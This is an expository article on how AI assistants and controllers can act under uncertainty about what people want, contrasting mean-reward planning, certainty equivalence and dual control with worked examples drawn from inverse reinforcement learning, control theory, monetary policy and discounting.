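# When acting on the average of uncertain human values goes wrong

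## What does it mean to act on the average of possible human values?

An AI assistant knows only part of what its users want, because they leave most of their preferences unsaid and sometimes misstate the rest. One approach from AI research is for the assistant to list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility, and choose the action that scores best on average, weighted by those probabilities. Economists and control engineers have studied closely related rules since the 1950s, mostly for steering economies and machines whose workings they could only estimate. The rule is exactly right under some conditions and fails badly under others, and loose use of the word "average" makes these cases hard to tell apart.

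A reward function gives each outcome or course of action a number for how good it is for the person served. A policy specifies an action for every situation the assistant may meet. Since actions have effects over many steps, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score a policy by the sum R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …, where R is the reward function, s₁, s₂, … are successive states of the world, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects which states follow, so the goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average of that sum over everything that might happen.

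The assistant does not know R. Its belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the reward functions that might be the true one. Ramachandran and Amir study inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. They give an example with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions, each with its high value at a different state, are reasonable explanations of the same behaviour. They therefore keep the whole distribution instead of settling on one reward function, and update it by Bayes' rule. Each choice the person makes raises the probability of the reward functions under which it was a good choice, and raises it more if the observer believes the person is more competent.

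*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a two-player game, later called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same world, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward function depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only prior probabilities for its possible values. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a designer adding either as a separate goal. The paper proves that the best pair of policies can be found by solving a single-agent planning problem with a hidden state, and that the robot can play its part optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

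That planning problem is hard to solve exactly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the general task "wildly intractable", and Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, get exact solutions only for a special class of games in which a single human action can reveal the goal. Approximate methods have been applied to much larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which credits Fern and colleagues with an earlier version of the model, lists previous studies with around ten or fewer candidate reward parameters; its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the model to assistants built on language models. The candidates are user intents in ordinary language, and the assistant decides when to ask a clarifying question based on the question's value of information, which is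 how much expected reward rises if the assistant can learn the answer before it acts.

### Plan A, plan B and a compromise

Suppose a user wants either a week by the sea (plan A) or a week in the mountains (plan B). The assistant assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. The right plan is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 0. A compromise, with a few days of each, is worth m whichever plan the user wants. The assistant can also ask first. The user answers truthfully, but the question takes time and patience, which reduces the value of the outcome by c.

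| Option | If the user wants A (0.6) | If the user wants B (0.4) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Plan B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Compromise | m | m | m |
| Ask, then do as told | 10 − c | 10 − c | 10 − c |

Among the options that don't involve asking the user, the compromise wins only if m exceeds 6. Averaging therefore doesn't inherently favor compromise. Plan A beats a split week worth 5, despite a 40% chance of leaving the user with nothing. But averaging favors a split week worth 7, even though the user would prefer another plan whatever their values turn out to be.

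Asking is worth 10 − c, because the assistant then always carries out the right plan. It is better than plan A when c is below 4, and better than the compromise when c is below 10 − m. Before subtracting c, asking adds 4 to the expected reward of the best option without asking if m is at most 6, and 10 − m if m is higher. These comparisons assume that a reward of 10 for the sea and a reward of 10 for the mountains represent the same amount of good.

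### Four rules that pass for averaging

The last column of the table comes from maximising mean reward, which is the sum of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability. The mean reward is 6 for plan A, 4 for plan B and m for the compromise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the rule with office supplies. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of both. The human goes first and makes two items, choosing two staples when θ is below one third. If the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and then sees the human make two staples, it should act as though θ were 1/6, the midpoint of the remaining range. Ninety staples then score 75 and the mixed batch scores 50. If the human had made one of each, the mean would be 1/2 and the mixed batch would win by 50 to 45.

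The robot in that example averages θ itself, which does no harm because the reward is linear in θ. When the reward is not linear, using the mean θ in the formula is a different rule from averaging the rewards. Suppose the holiday plans lie on a line, with plan A at 0, plan B at 1 and the compromise at 0.5, and an option at point x is worth 10 − 10|x − θ| to a user whose ideal is θ. For users at 0 and 1, this reproduces the table with m = 5. The mean of θ is 0.4, at which plan A scores 6, plan B scores 4 and the compromise scores 9. The assistant therefore picks the compromise, which is worth 5 to either user. The score of 9 is correct for a user whose ideal is 0.4, but the assistant's belief gives that user zero probability.

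The plug-in rule also depends on notation, as van de Water and Willems showed in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory* (1981). An engineer may describe a system by an unknown quantity a, or by its square root b. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its mean is 2. But b is then equally likely to be 0 or 2, so its mean is 1, and the "average" system has a = 1 instead of a = 2.

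Their remedy was to find the best action for each possible value of the unknowns, then take the probability-weighted mean of those actions. The result no longer depends on the notation for the unknowns, and in the standard problem of control theory, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, it is also the best action. In other problems, the mean of two good actions can be a bad one. For example, when a robot learns from human demonstrators, some of whom pass an obstacle on the left and some on the right, a policy that learns their mean velocity heads straight into the obstacle, as *ODE Policy* (2026) illustrates.

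Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested this on a simulated task with two demonstrated routes. Controllers that sampled one route had a success rate 0.72 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a controller that averaged the routes. The gap vanished when the average of the two routes was a clear path, and it did not follow the predicted pattern on Yang's other tasks. *ODE Policy* reports such sharply divided choices in only a small part of robot tasks. These robots copy movements and hold no belief about anyone's reward function, so the results are evidence about the effects of averaging actions but weak evidence of how often assistants will meet the problem. A robot that maximised mean reward would not steer into the obstacle, because a collision scores badly whichever route the user prefers.

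Acting on the single most likely hypothesis involves no averaging, but it can lead to the same choice as maximising mean reward. In the holiday example, both select plan A while m is below 6. At m = 7, mean reward favours the compromise, while an assistant that assumes the person wants the sea compares 10 with 7 and books the sea. Acting on the most likely hypothesis is common. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) fitted most earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning into a framework that selects the single most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir had objected that when a belief has several peaks, the tallest peak represents it less well than the mean does.

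The difference also affects how early an assistant can start to help. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) consider a robot arm that a user steers towards one of several objects. Many earlier systems predict one goal and scale their help to their confidence in it, so they help little while two objects are equally likely. An assistant that weighs all the possible goals can already move the arm forward if that brings it closer to both objects.

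### Three levels of policy

These rules differ in what they average, but policies also differ in how they treat the belief while planning. A certainty-equivalent policy is the one that would be best if the current estimate were known to be true. A fixed-belief policy maximises expected reward over the whole belief but plans as if that belief will never change. The most demanding kind of policy plans for its belief to change and counts the information gained from each action as one of that action's effects. Control theorists call this dual control. With m = 7, c = 1 and the most likely plan as the estimate, all three policies choose differently.

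| Policy | Assumption while planning | Choice | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | The user wants A | Plan A | 6 |
| Fixed-belief | The odds stay at 0.6 and 0.4 | Compromise | 7 |
| Plans for its belief to change | An answer will settle the matter | Ask | 9 |

The fixed-belief policy rejects the question because it assumes the odds will still be 0.6 and 0.4 after the answer, so asking would only lower the reward from 7 to 6. The certainty-equivalent policy treats its estimate as certain, so a question has no uncertainty to resolve. Its behaviour depends on which estimate it uses. If it uses the mean reward function, it also chooses the compromise, and under conditions set out in the next section it always matches the fixed-belief policy.

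The term "certainty equivalence" comes from economics. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* credits the theorem behind it to Simon in 1956 and Theil in 1957, and the course notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) credit Simon with the phrase. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under certain conditions a planner who maximises expected utility over several periods takes the same first action as one who sets every uncertain quantity to its mean. So the phrase began as the name of a proven equality, but it is now also used for the method of replacing uncertain quantities with their means, even in problems where the equality fails. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, writes "heuristic certainty equivalence" to distinguish the method from the equality.

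A fixed-belief policy plans as if its beliefs will not change, but the assistant can still learn. Javdani and colleagues describe a planner of this type by Hauser, which computes the movement with the lowest expected cost on the assumption that no more information will arrive, follows it for a while, updates its probabilities from what the user does, and plans again. It learns from the user's actions but never acts in order to learn. Their own method instead assumes that the user's goal will become fully known at the next step, so it has no reason to act to gain information either. Javdani and colleagues defend this for their setting, where the user steers all the time and would probably find constant questions frustrating.

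Other literatures use different names for these ideas. Kendrick and Amman (2006), in *A Classification System for Economic Stochastic Control Models*, admit that they had often debated what to call a given method. They prefer "optimal feedback" to "certainty equivalence", partly because the older name suggests that one may ignore uncertainty. They call fixed-belief policies "expected optimal feedback", while engineers call them "open loop feedback". They classify certainty equivalence and fixed-belief policies as passive learning, and dual control as active learning.

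A more sophisticated level does not guarantee a better result in practice. Norman simulated all three on a small system with unknown coefficients, in which the controller had ten periods and a target to hit in the last one. With the target at 100, the average loss over 100 runs was 1,726 for certainty equivalence, 3,512 for the fixed-belief policy and 163 for an approximate form of dual control. With the target at 1,000, the fixed-belief policy did better than certainty equivalence, with a loss of 83,697 against 161,511, and dual control again did best, at 5,963. In another version, where early actions had longer-lasting effects and the target was only 10, the fixed-belief policy did better than dual control, with a loss of 15.1 against 19.0, and repeat runs gave the same order. Norman attributed dual control's worse result to the approximation, which often overestimated the value of an early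 experiment that the controller then had to use the next period to undo.

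## When is acting on the average exactly right?

If an assistant will learn nothing more about what the user wants, planning for the mean reward function is exactly optimal, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix a policy π, and let n(s) be the expected number of times it visits state s, where a visit at the first step counts as 1, a visit at the second step as γ, at the third as γ², and so on. If the true reward function is R, the expected return of π is

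V(π, R) = Σₛ n(s) R(s).

The counts n(s) depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on R. Now suppose the belief gives probability pᵢ to the reward function Rᵢ. The expected return over the whole belief is

Σᵢ pᵢ V(π, Rᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ n(s) Rᵢ(s) = Σₛ n(s) Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s) = V(π, R̄),

where R̄ = Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ is the mean reward function. The equality holds for every policy, so the policy that is best for R̄ is also best on average over the belief.

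Ramachandran and Amir proved this in matrix form and pointed out its practical use. Solving one ordinary planning problem gives the policy that does best on average over a distribution of reward functions, which looks difficult to find directly. This policy also minimises the expected shortfall from what a fully informed assistant would achieve, because that benchmark doesn't depend on π.

The proof works only if the visit counts are the same under every Rᵢ. They differ if the assistant can respond to evidence about R, since an assistant that hears the user's answer goes to the sea under one reward function and to the mountains under another. They also differ if what the user wants is correlated with facts about the world. For example, if people who prefer the mountains are more likely to own a car, the same policy leads to different journeys depending on which reward function is true.

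Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to one part of an assistance game in which the robot is an apprentice. The human and robot take turns in a learning phase, and then the robot works alone in a deployment phase. It gets no more evidence about θ during deployment, so it can plan for the mean reward, as it did with the paperclips and staples. The result doesn't extend to the whole game, because the human's actions in the learning phase change what the robot does later.

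### Probabilities as weights

In *Probabilities, weights, sums*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) considers an agent that has to maximise 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. The 0.5s could be probabilities, if only one of the reward functions is right, or weights, if both matter equally. An agent that expects no further evidence about its reward function should act the same way in either case. More generally, such an agent should act the same way under any two beliefs with the same mean reward function. One of Armstrong's examples is an even chance of 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁, which also averages to 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂.

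The beliefs stop being equivalent once the agent can learn. Let R₁ be the reward function of the user who wants the sea and R₂ that of the user who wants the mountains, and suppose the compromise is worth at most 5 to either.

| Belief | Best average without asking | Average after a free, truthful answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Even odds on R₁ and R₂ | 5 | 10 | 5 |
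| Even odds on 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁ | 5 | 15 | 10 |

An assistant that stores only the mean reward function can choose the best plan, but it can't work out whether a question is worth asking.

### Squared distance to an unknown target

Control problems often have a target instead of a list of options. Suppose an assistant picks a number x, the user's ideal is an unknown number θ with mean μ and variance σ², and the cost is the squared distance (x − θ)². Write x − θ as (x − μ) + (μ − θ) and square it. The cross term 2(x − μ)(μ − θ) averages to zero, because μ is the mean of θ. This leaves

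E[(x − θ)²] = (x − μ)² + σ².

The best choice is x = μ. The variance adds the same amount to the loss for every x, so it makes the outcome worse without changing which x is best.

In the holiday example, with the sea at 0 and the mountains at 1, μ is 0.4 and σ² is 0.24. If a plan at x has reward 10 − 10(x − θ)², plan A averages 6, plan B averages 4 and a plan at 0.4 averages 7.6. An assistant that treats θ as 0.4 overestimates the reward of that last plan as 10 but still picks the best plan. When the reward depended on the distance |x − θ|, the same substitution led to a bad choice. Squaring helps because (x − θ)² expands to x² − 2xθ + θ². The only term containing both x and θ is linear in θ, and θ² is the same for every plan, so replacing θ by its mean leaves all comparisons between plans unchanged.

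The mean is also the best choice under some other costs, for particular beliefs. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) shows this for a cost equal to the fourth power of the distance and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief. But the result depends on the belief being symmetric. With the lopsided odds of the holiday example, the best plan under the fourth-power cost is at about 0.47 rather than at the mean. Under the squared cost, the mean is best for any belief with a finite variance.

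### Decisions over time

The theorem of Simon and Theil extends the quadratic case to a series of decisions. Suppose a controller wants to keep a quantity y near zero. In each period y changes to ay + bu + ε, where u is the controller's action and ε is a random disturbance with mean zero and variance σ². Each period costs qy² + ru². When one action remains, the expected cost still to come is

ru² + q(ay + bu)² + qσ².

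Again, the action does not affect the variance term. The lowest achievable cost is then a multiple of y² plus a constant, so the same calculation works for each earlier period, back to the first.

QuantEcon checks this numerically with a = 0.9, b = q = r = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The best action is about −0.52 times the current y at every noise level, although raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3 raises the expected total loss by about 252. The planner can therefore forecast without regard to its goals, then optimise as if the forecasts were certain.

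Van de Water and Willems showed that when the controller must also estimate y from noisy measurements, the optimal action is still the mean of the actions that would be best with full information. A controller that knew the current state and every future disturbance would choose an action that is linear in all of them. The mean of a linear function is the function's value at the mean, so averaging the actions gives the same result as computing the action from the average of the unknowns.

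All of this assumes that a and b are known. If b is uncertain, its variance multiplies u², so it does affect the choice, as the economist William Brainard showed in 1967.

### When actions do not change what will be learned

Noisy measurements add another condition, because the controller's expected future cost then includes a term for the error in its estimates. If its actions can reduce that error, it has a reason to depart from the certainty-equivalent action. Control theorists say that such actions have a dual effect, because they influence both the system and the controller's future uncertainty about it.

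In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem about linear systems with quadratic costs and any kind of measurement. They concluded that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if there is no dual effect, meaning that the variance of the estimation error doesn't depend on past actions. An assistant that can ask questions fails this condition, because asking makes its later estimate more accurate.

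A dual effect is the effect of an agent's actions on how much it will learn. When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the average of its possible future beliefs equals its present belief, whatever the agent does. Armstrong calls a learning process with this property "unriggable". The agent's actions can still determine whether those future beliefs stay close to the present one or spread out towards certainty.

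The "only if" half of the 1974 theorem is false. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in its proof and gave a counterexample. The state of their system is initially Gaussian with mean zero, and the controller's only useful measurement, at the second step, reveals the state's sign. This measurement is most informative when the two signs are equally likely, and the first action can change those odds, so there is a dual effect. But the way to keep the odds even is to do nothing, which is also the certainty-equivalent action.

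Derpich and Yüksel also weakened the condition for the half of the theorem that still holds. Actions need to leave estimation errors unchanged only within some set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. They describe a sensor that is exact when the state is near the target and noisy when it is far away. Some actions could push the state into the noisy region, but the best controller never does this when disturbances are bounded, so it can ignore the dual effect.

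Wang and colleagues study a simpler model, in which a controller chooses u, observes θu plus noise, and has to learn θ. A larger u makes θ easier to distinguish from the noise, and u = 0 gives no information about θ. Acting on the estimate is still optimal at a given step if the expected future cost doesn't depend on u. Under smoothness conditions, they prove that information has no effect on expected future cost exactly when that cost equals the average, over the controller's belief about θ, of what the cost would be if it knew θ. The controller then does as well on average without knowing θ, so it gains nothing by learning. The result covers a single decision step, and they leave open whether such future costs arise throughout a complete control problem.

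Where learning does matter, the loss from ignoring it can keep growing. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems in which small actions produce weak measurements. When measurements carry an intermediate amount of information, certainty equivalence saves at most a fixed amount over the best sequence of actions chosen in advance, however long the system runs. A policy that occasionally probes saves an amount over that same sequence that grows in proportion to the running time.

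### How much a wrong estimate costs

In practice a controller often has to estimate a and b too. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyses a controller that fits a model to data and then acts as if the model were true. If the errors in the model are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the controller's long-run cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times ε². Dean and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of a constant times ε for a robust controller, which allows for errors in the model.

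The bound contains a square because the right controller settings minimize the cost. The slope of the cost is zero at that minimum, so a small mistake in the settings raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the mistake, and the mistake is at most proportional to ε. Halving the error in the model cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data makes this bound a hundred times smaller and Dean and colleagues' bound ten times smaller.

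This makes certainty equivalence a strong baseline. It takes little computation, and once the estimate is good, a more careful method can reduce the loss only slightly. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a fixed-belief policy, which chooses the controller with the lowest average loss over a range of plausible systems. With enough data, both methods reduce the loss at the best possible rate. The paper also proves a better guarantee for a form of robust control, showing that its loss also shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, though with a less favourable constant. Part of the earlier gap therefore came from the analysis, not from robust control itself.

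Mania and colleagues note that they can guarantee stability under certainty equivalence only with a much smaller ε than the robust controller needs. No single threshold for ε works for all systems. For example, suppose y persists unless the controller acts. If the true b is tiny but the estimate is zero, the controller's planning problem has no solution, however small the error. The guarantee also takes the data as given, whereas a controller that learns as it acts may need to add exploration noise. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) extends the analysis beyond linear-quadratic problems and bounds the loss based on how accurately the controller estimates the state.

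Mania and colleagues also assume that the controller knows its cost function, so their result covers errors about the world, not errors about what someone wants. The reasoning carries over to a user with an unknown ideal point θ if the assistant can choose any x and the cost is (x − θ)², but not to a choice among a few separate options. In the paperclip example, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ) and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot should switch at θ = 4/9. If the true θ is ε below 4/9 and the estimate is just above it, the robot makes the mixed batch and loses 90ε, so halving the error only halves the loss.

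### Five assumptions

The case for acting on the average rests on five assumptions:

1. The problem is linear in the right places. Expected return is always linear in the reward function, but replacing a parameter by its mean is safe only if the reward is linear in that parameter, apart from terms that the choice can't affect. The goal must also be the average itself. A user who would give up some average reward to avoid a terrible outcome has a different goal.
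2. The assistant's actions don't change what it will learn, or it has nothing to gain from learning.
3. The candidate reward functions use comparable scales. Doubling every reward of the user who wants the mountains leaves that user's preferences unchanged, but it raises plan B's average from 4 to 8, above plan A's 6.
4. The values belong to one person. If 60% of a group want the sea and 40% want the mountains, the arithmetic is the same, but plan A is then certain to leave 40% of the group with nothing.
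5. The belief contains the truth. The proof concerns the average over the reward functions that the assistant has considered. If the user wants to stay at home and the belief gives that no probability, even the plan with the highest average may be worthless to them.

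## What goes wrong when a single best guess replaces the belief?

When the reward isn't linear in an uncertain number, an assistant that replaces the number with its mean can pick the wrong option, act too strongly or too weakly, or misjudge the value of a distant benefit by a factor of hundreds. In the examples below, the belief is correct and nobody learns anything new, so the substitution is the only source of error.

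### Two ideal points

Suppose a user's ideal is at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the assistant chooses a point x. If the loss is the squared distance from x to the ideal, the best choice is again the mean, x = 0. The loss there is always 1, while the loss at either end is 0 or 4, which averages 2.

Now suppose that anything more than 0.5 from the ideal is a complete failure. The midpoint, 0, is 1 away from both possible ideals and always fails, while either end succeeds half the time. An assistant that treats 0 as the user's ideal picks the midpoint and expects certain success, whereas one that averages over its belief expects the midpoint to fail and picks one of the ends.

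Many users fall between these extremes. Suppose the two possible ideals are 2 units apart and the reward is exp(−d²/2w²), where d is the distance from the user's ideal and w measures the user's tolerance. With w = 2, choosing the midpoint gives an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for choosing either ideal. With w = 0.5, the midpoint gives 0.14 and either ideal gives 0.50. The midpoint is the best choice exactly when w is at least 1, half the distance between the ideals.

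The most likely value, the usual alternative to the mean, can also fail. Suppose the ideal is −1 with probability 0.4, and 0.8, 1 or 1.2 with probability 0.2 each. A choice still succeeds if it is within 0.5 of the ideal. Choosing −1, the most likely value, succeeds with probability 0.4, but choosing 1 succeeds with probability 0.6.

| Choice | Position | Chance of success | Average squared distance |
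|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Likeliest value | −1 | 0.4 | 2.42 |
| Highest chance of success | 1 | 0.6 | 1.62 |

Acting on the likeliest value does worse because the three ideals near 1 split a probability of 0.6 between them, even though one choice would satisfy all three. For a continuous belief, the likeliest value also depends on which variable we use to express the belief, as the mean does. If θ has probability density e^(−θ) for positive θ, the density peaks at θ = 0. If we express the same belief in terms of the logarithm of θ, the density peaks at θ = 1.

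Each common estimate suits a particular loss. The mean minimises the average squared distance from the true value, and the median minimises the average distance. The most likely value is right when success requires an exact match. An assistant therefore can't pick the right estimate until it knows how the user's losses grow with distance, and once it knows that, it can average the losses over its belief directly.

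### An action of uncertain strength

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered policymakers who don't know how strongly their own actions will work. The same problem arises for an assistant that wants to warm a room by T degrees. Setting the heater to u warms the room by bu, where b has mean m and variance v. The average squared miss is

E[(bu − T)²] = (mu − T)² + vu².

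Raising u brings the average result closer to the target, but it also spreads the possible results further apart. The best setting is where the slope, 2m(mu − T) + 2vu, equals zero, which gives

u = mT / (m² + v).

The certainty-equivalent setting is T/m. With m = 1 and v = 1, the best setting is T/2, half the certainty-equivalent one.

For example, let T be 10 and let b be 0 or 2 with equal probability. At the certainty-equivalent setting of 10, the room warms by 0 or 20 degrees. Both results miss by 10, the same as leaving the heater off. At a setting of 5, the room warms by 0 or 10 degrees, which is exactly right half the time, and the average squared miss falls from 100 to 50. The room warms by only 5 degrees on average. Barlevy's *Policymaking under uncertainty* explains that the policymaker accepts missing the target on average in return for a less variable result. Unpredictable weather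 would not change the best setting, because it adds the same variance whatever the heater does.

Averaging the best actions, as van de Water and Willems proposed for a different problem, makes the error worse. If b is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the best settings for the two cases are 20 and 6.7. Their average, 13.3, gives an average squared miss of about 56, compared with 25 for the certainty-equivalent setting of 10 and 20 for the best single setting, 8.

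The cost of ignoring v grows quickly as the expected effect weakens. This table keeps the variance at 1.

| Mean effect m | Certainty-equivalent action | Its average loss | Best action | Its average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5T | 0.25T² | 0.4T | 0.2T² |
| 1 | T | T² | 0.5T | 0.5T² |
| 0.5 | 2T | 4T² | 0.4T | 0.8T² |
| 0.1 | 10T | 100T² | 0.1T | 0.99T² |

Doing nothing gives a loss of T², so the certainty-equivalent action is worse than inaction whenever the mean effect, m, is smaller than its standard deviation. The best action is strongest when m equals the standard deviation and weakens as m rises or falls from there. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, explains the decline at low values of m by the risk of perverse outcomes. When m is close to zero, a rise in interest rates has a substantial chance of raising inflation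 instead of lowering it.

### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Economists sometimes cite Brainard's result as a general argument for caution. Barlevy calls this misleading and notes that Brainard limited the result to certain types of uncertainty.

The best setting can also be higher than the certainty-equivalent one if the heater's strength is correlated with a disturbance. Suppose a disturbance c with mean zero also affects the room, and s is the covariance of b and c. The best setting becomes (mT − s)/(m² + v), which exceeds the certainty-equivalent setting when s is sufficiently negative. If s is negative, the heater tends to be strong when the disturbance is cold, so extra heating cancels part of the disturbance.

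In *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen credit Chow (1975) and Craine (1979) with showing that uncertainty can call for more aggressive policy than certainty equivalence does. In *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, Shupp (1976) reads Chow as attributing such cases to correlation between the uncertain coefficients. Shupp also identifies a separate cause, which is uncertainty about how much of today's problem will persist.

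A small example shows how this works. A policymaker faces a gap of 10 and can close u of it today at a cost of u². The remaining gap, 10 − u, costs its square today. By tomorrow it has become a(10 − u), which costs its square again. The expected total is

u² + (1 + E[a²])(10 − u)².

If a is certain to be 1, the best u is 6.7. If a is 0 or 2 with equal probability, its mean is still 1, but E[a²] is 2 and the best u rises to 7.5. Uncertain persistence increases the average loss from any remaining gap, so it is worth closing more of the gap now. Shupp's result requires a penalty on action, because without one the policymaker would close the whole gap in both cases.

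In the standard model that Shupp analyses, uncertainty about persistence strengthens the best response, uncertainty about the action's effect weakens it, and random disturbances leave it unchanged. But in a model of wage and price controls, where the loss also depends on the product of the action and the current state, uncertainty about the action's effect can strengthen the response instead. The best response therefore depends on the shape of the loss as well as on which quantity is uncertain.

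Barlevy gives a version in which each disturbance carries over a fraction ρ of the previous one. The policymaker must respond to the last disturbance in a fixed proportion and can't revise it by learning ρ, so this is a fixed-belief policy. If ρ were known, the best proportion would be ρ itself. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, its mean is 0.6, but the best proportion is about 0.80. The long-run variance of the disturbances is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.1 when ρ is 0.3 and 5.3 when ρ is 0.9, so the same mistake causes a larger loss when ρ is 0.9. Using 0.80 instead of 0.6 removes about 43% of the loss due to not knowing ρ. Barlevy also shows that worst-case rules are cautious in Brainard's problem and forceful in this one, so one can't tell from the direction of the adjustment which criterion a policymaker is using.

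*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) found the same effect in a dynamic model of the economy. A central bank that is unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond more aggressively, because this reduces uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters dampens the response. A stronger response can reduce uncertainty about the outcome without being an experiment. In the example with the gap of 10, closing more of the gap leaves less for the unknown a to multiply, but it provides no information about a.

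Which effect dominates in a real economy is an empirical question. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* reports that Sack could explain much of the difference between actual US interest rates and a model's recommendations by allowing for uncertain parameters, and that Martin and Salmon obtained similar results for the UK. In a model of the Australian economy, however, Shuetrim and Thompson found that uncertainty could make policy more or less active, depending on where the uncertainty lay. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) uses an estimated model of the euro area to argue for raising interest rates earlier, in case inflation proves more persistent than expected.

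### Uncertain discount rates

A policy's return is linear in the reward function but not in the discount factor γ, because later rewards are multiplied by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. An assistant that is unsure how much its user cares about the distant future therefore can't safely replace γ with its average. Economists face the same problem when they value public projects, because a benefit that arrives in t years is discounted by a factor of e^(−rt), which isn't linear in the discount rate r.

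Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that one should average the discount factors instead of the discount rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7% for the whole period, with equal probability. Over 200 years the two factors are about 0.135 and 0.0000008, and their average is 0.068, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.35%. The mean rate of 4% gives a factor of 0.00034, which makes the present value of a benefit 200 years away about 200 times smaller.

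| Years until $1,000 arrives | Value at the mean rate of 4% | Average of the values at 1% and 7% | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $960.79 | $961.22 | 3.96% |
| 10 | $670.32 | $700.71 | 3.56% |
| 100 | $18.32 | $184.40 | 1.69% |
| 200 | $0.34 | $67.67 | 1.35% |
| 400 | $0.0001 | $9.16 | 1.17% |

Weitzman proves that the rate falls towards the lowest possible one by writing the rate at time t as an average of the candidate rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. The discount factor shrinks faster for a higher rate, so that rate's share of the total weight approaches zero. After 100 years, the weight on 7% has fallen from a half to about 0.25%, and the rate from one year to the next is close to 1%. The equivalent rates in the table fall more slowly because they also cover the early years.

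Even an unlikely low rate can greatly raise the average value. If 1% has a probability of only 0.1, the $1,000 due in 200 years is still worth $13.53 on average, equivalent to discounting at a constant 2.15%. Discounting at the mean rate of 6.4% gives about 0.28 of a cent, and the most likely rate, 7%, gives less than a tenth of a cent.

The argument depends on the rate being persistent. If the rate were 1% or 7% independently each year, high and low years would largely cancel. The equivalent rate would remain 3.96% at every horizon, and the $1,000 due in 200 years would be worth about $0.37. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports that models estimated from two centuries of US interest rates show persistent shocks, which supports a declining rate, but that how fast the rate declines depends heavily on the choice of model. Britain's official schedule falls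 from 3.5% to an equivalent constant rate of 2% over 300 years, and France's from 4% to 2.2%.

Weitzman's average also measures value in today's dollars. Someone who invested a fixed sum and counted dollars in 200 years would average the growth factors e² and e¹⁴ and get an equivalent rate of 6.65%. The two answers conflict because a dollar does different amounts of good in a rich future and a poor one, so an average of dollars isn't an average of reward. Cropper and colleagues describe a second approach that values consumption by the utility it provides. The discount rate can also decline under this approach if the uncertainty about growth persists. In one of their examples, average growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and the rate falls from 3.7% to 2% over 300 years.

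### What averaging over the belief repairs

A fixed-belief policy averages the rewards instead of the parameters, so it goes to one of the two ends, sets the heater to 5 and values the distant $1,000 at $67.67. It needs no extra rule for caution or for the far future. The errors from using the mean parameter are therefore evidence against that form of certainty equivalence, not against maximising expected reward.

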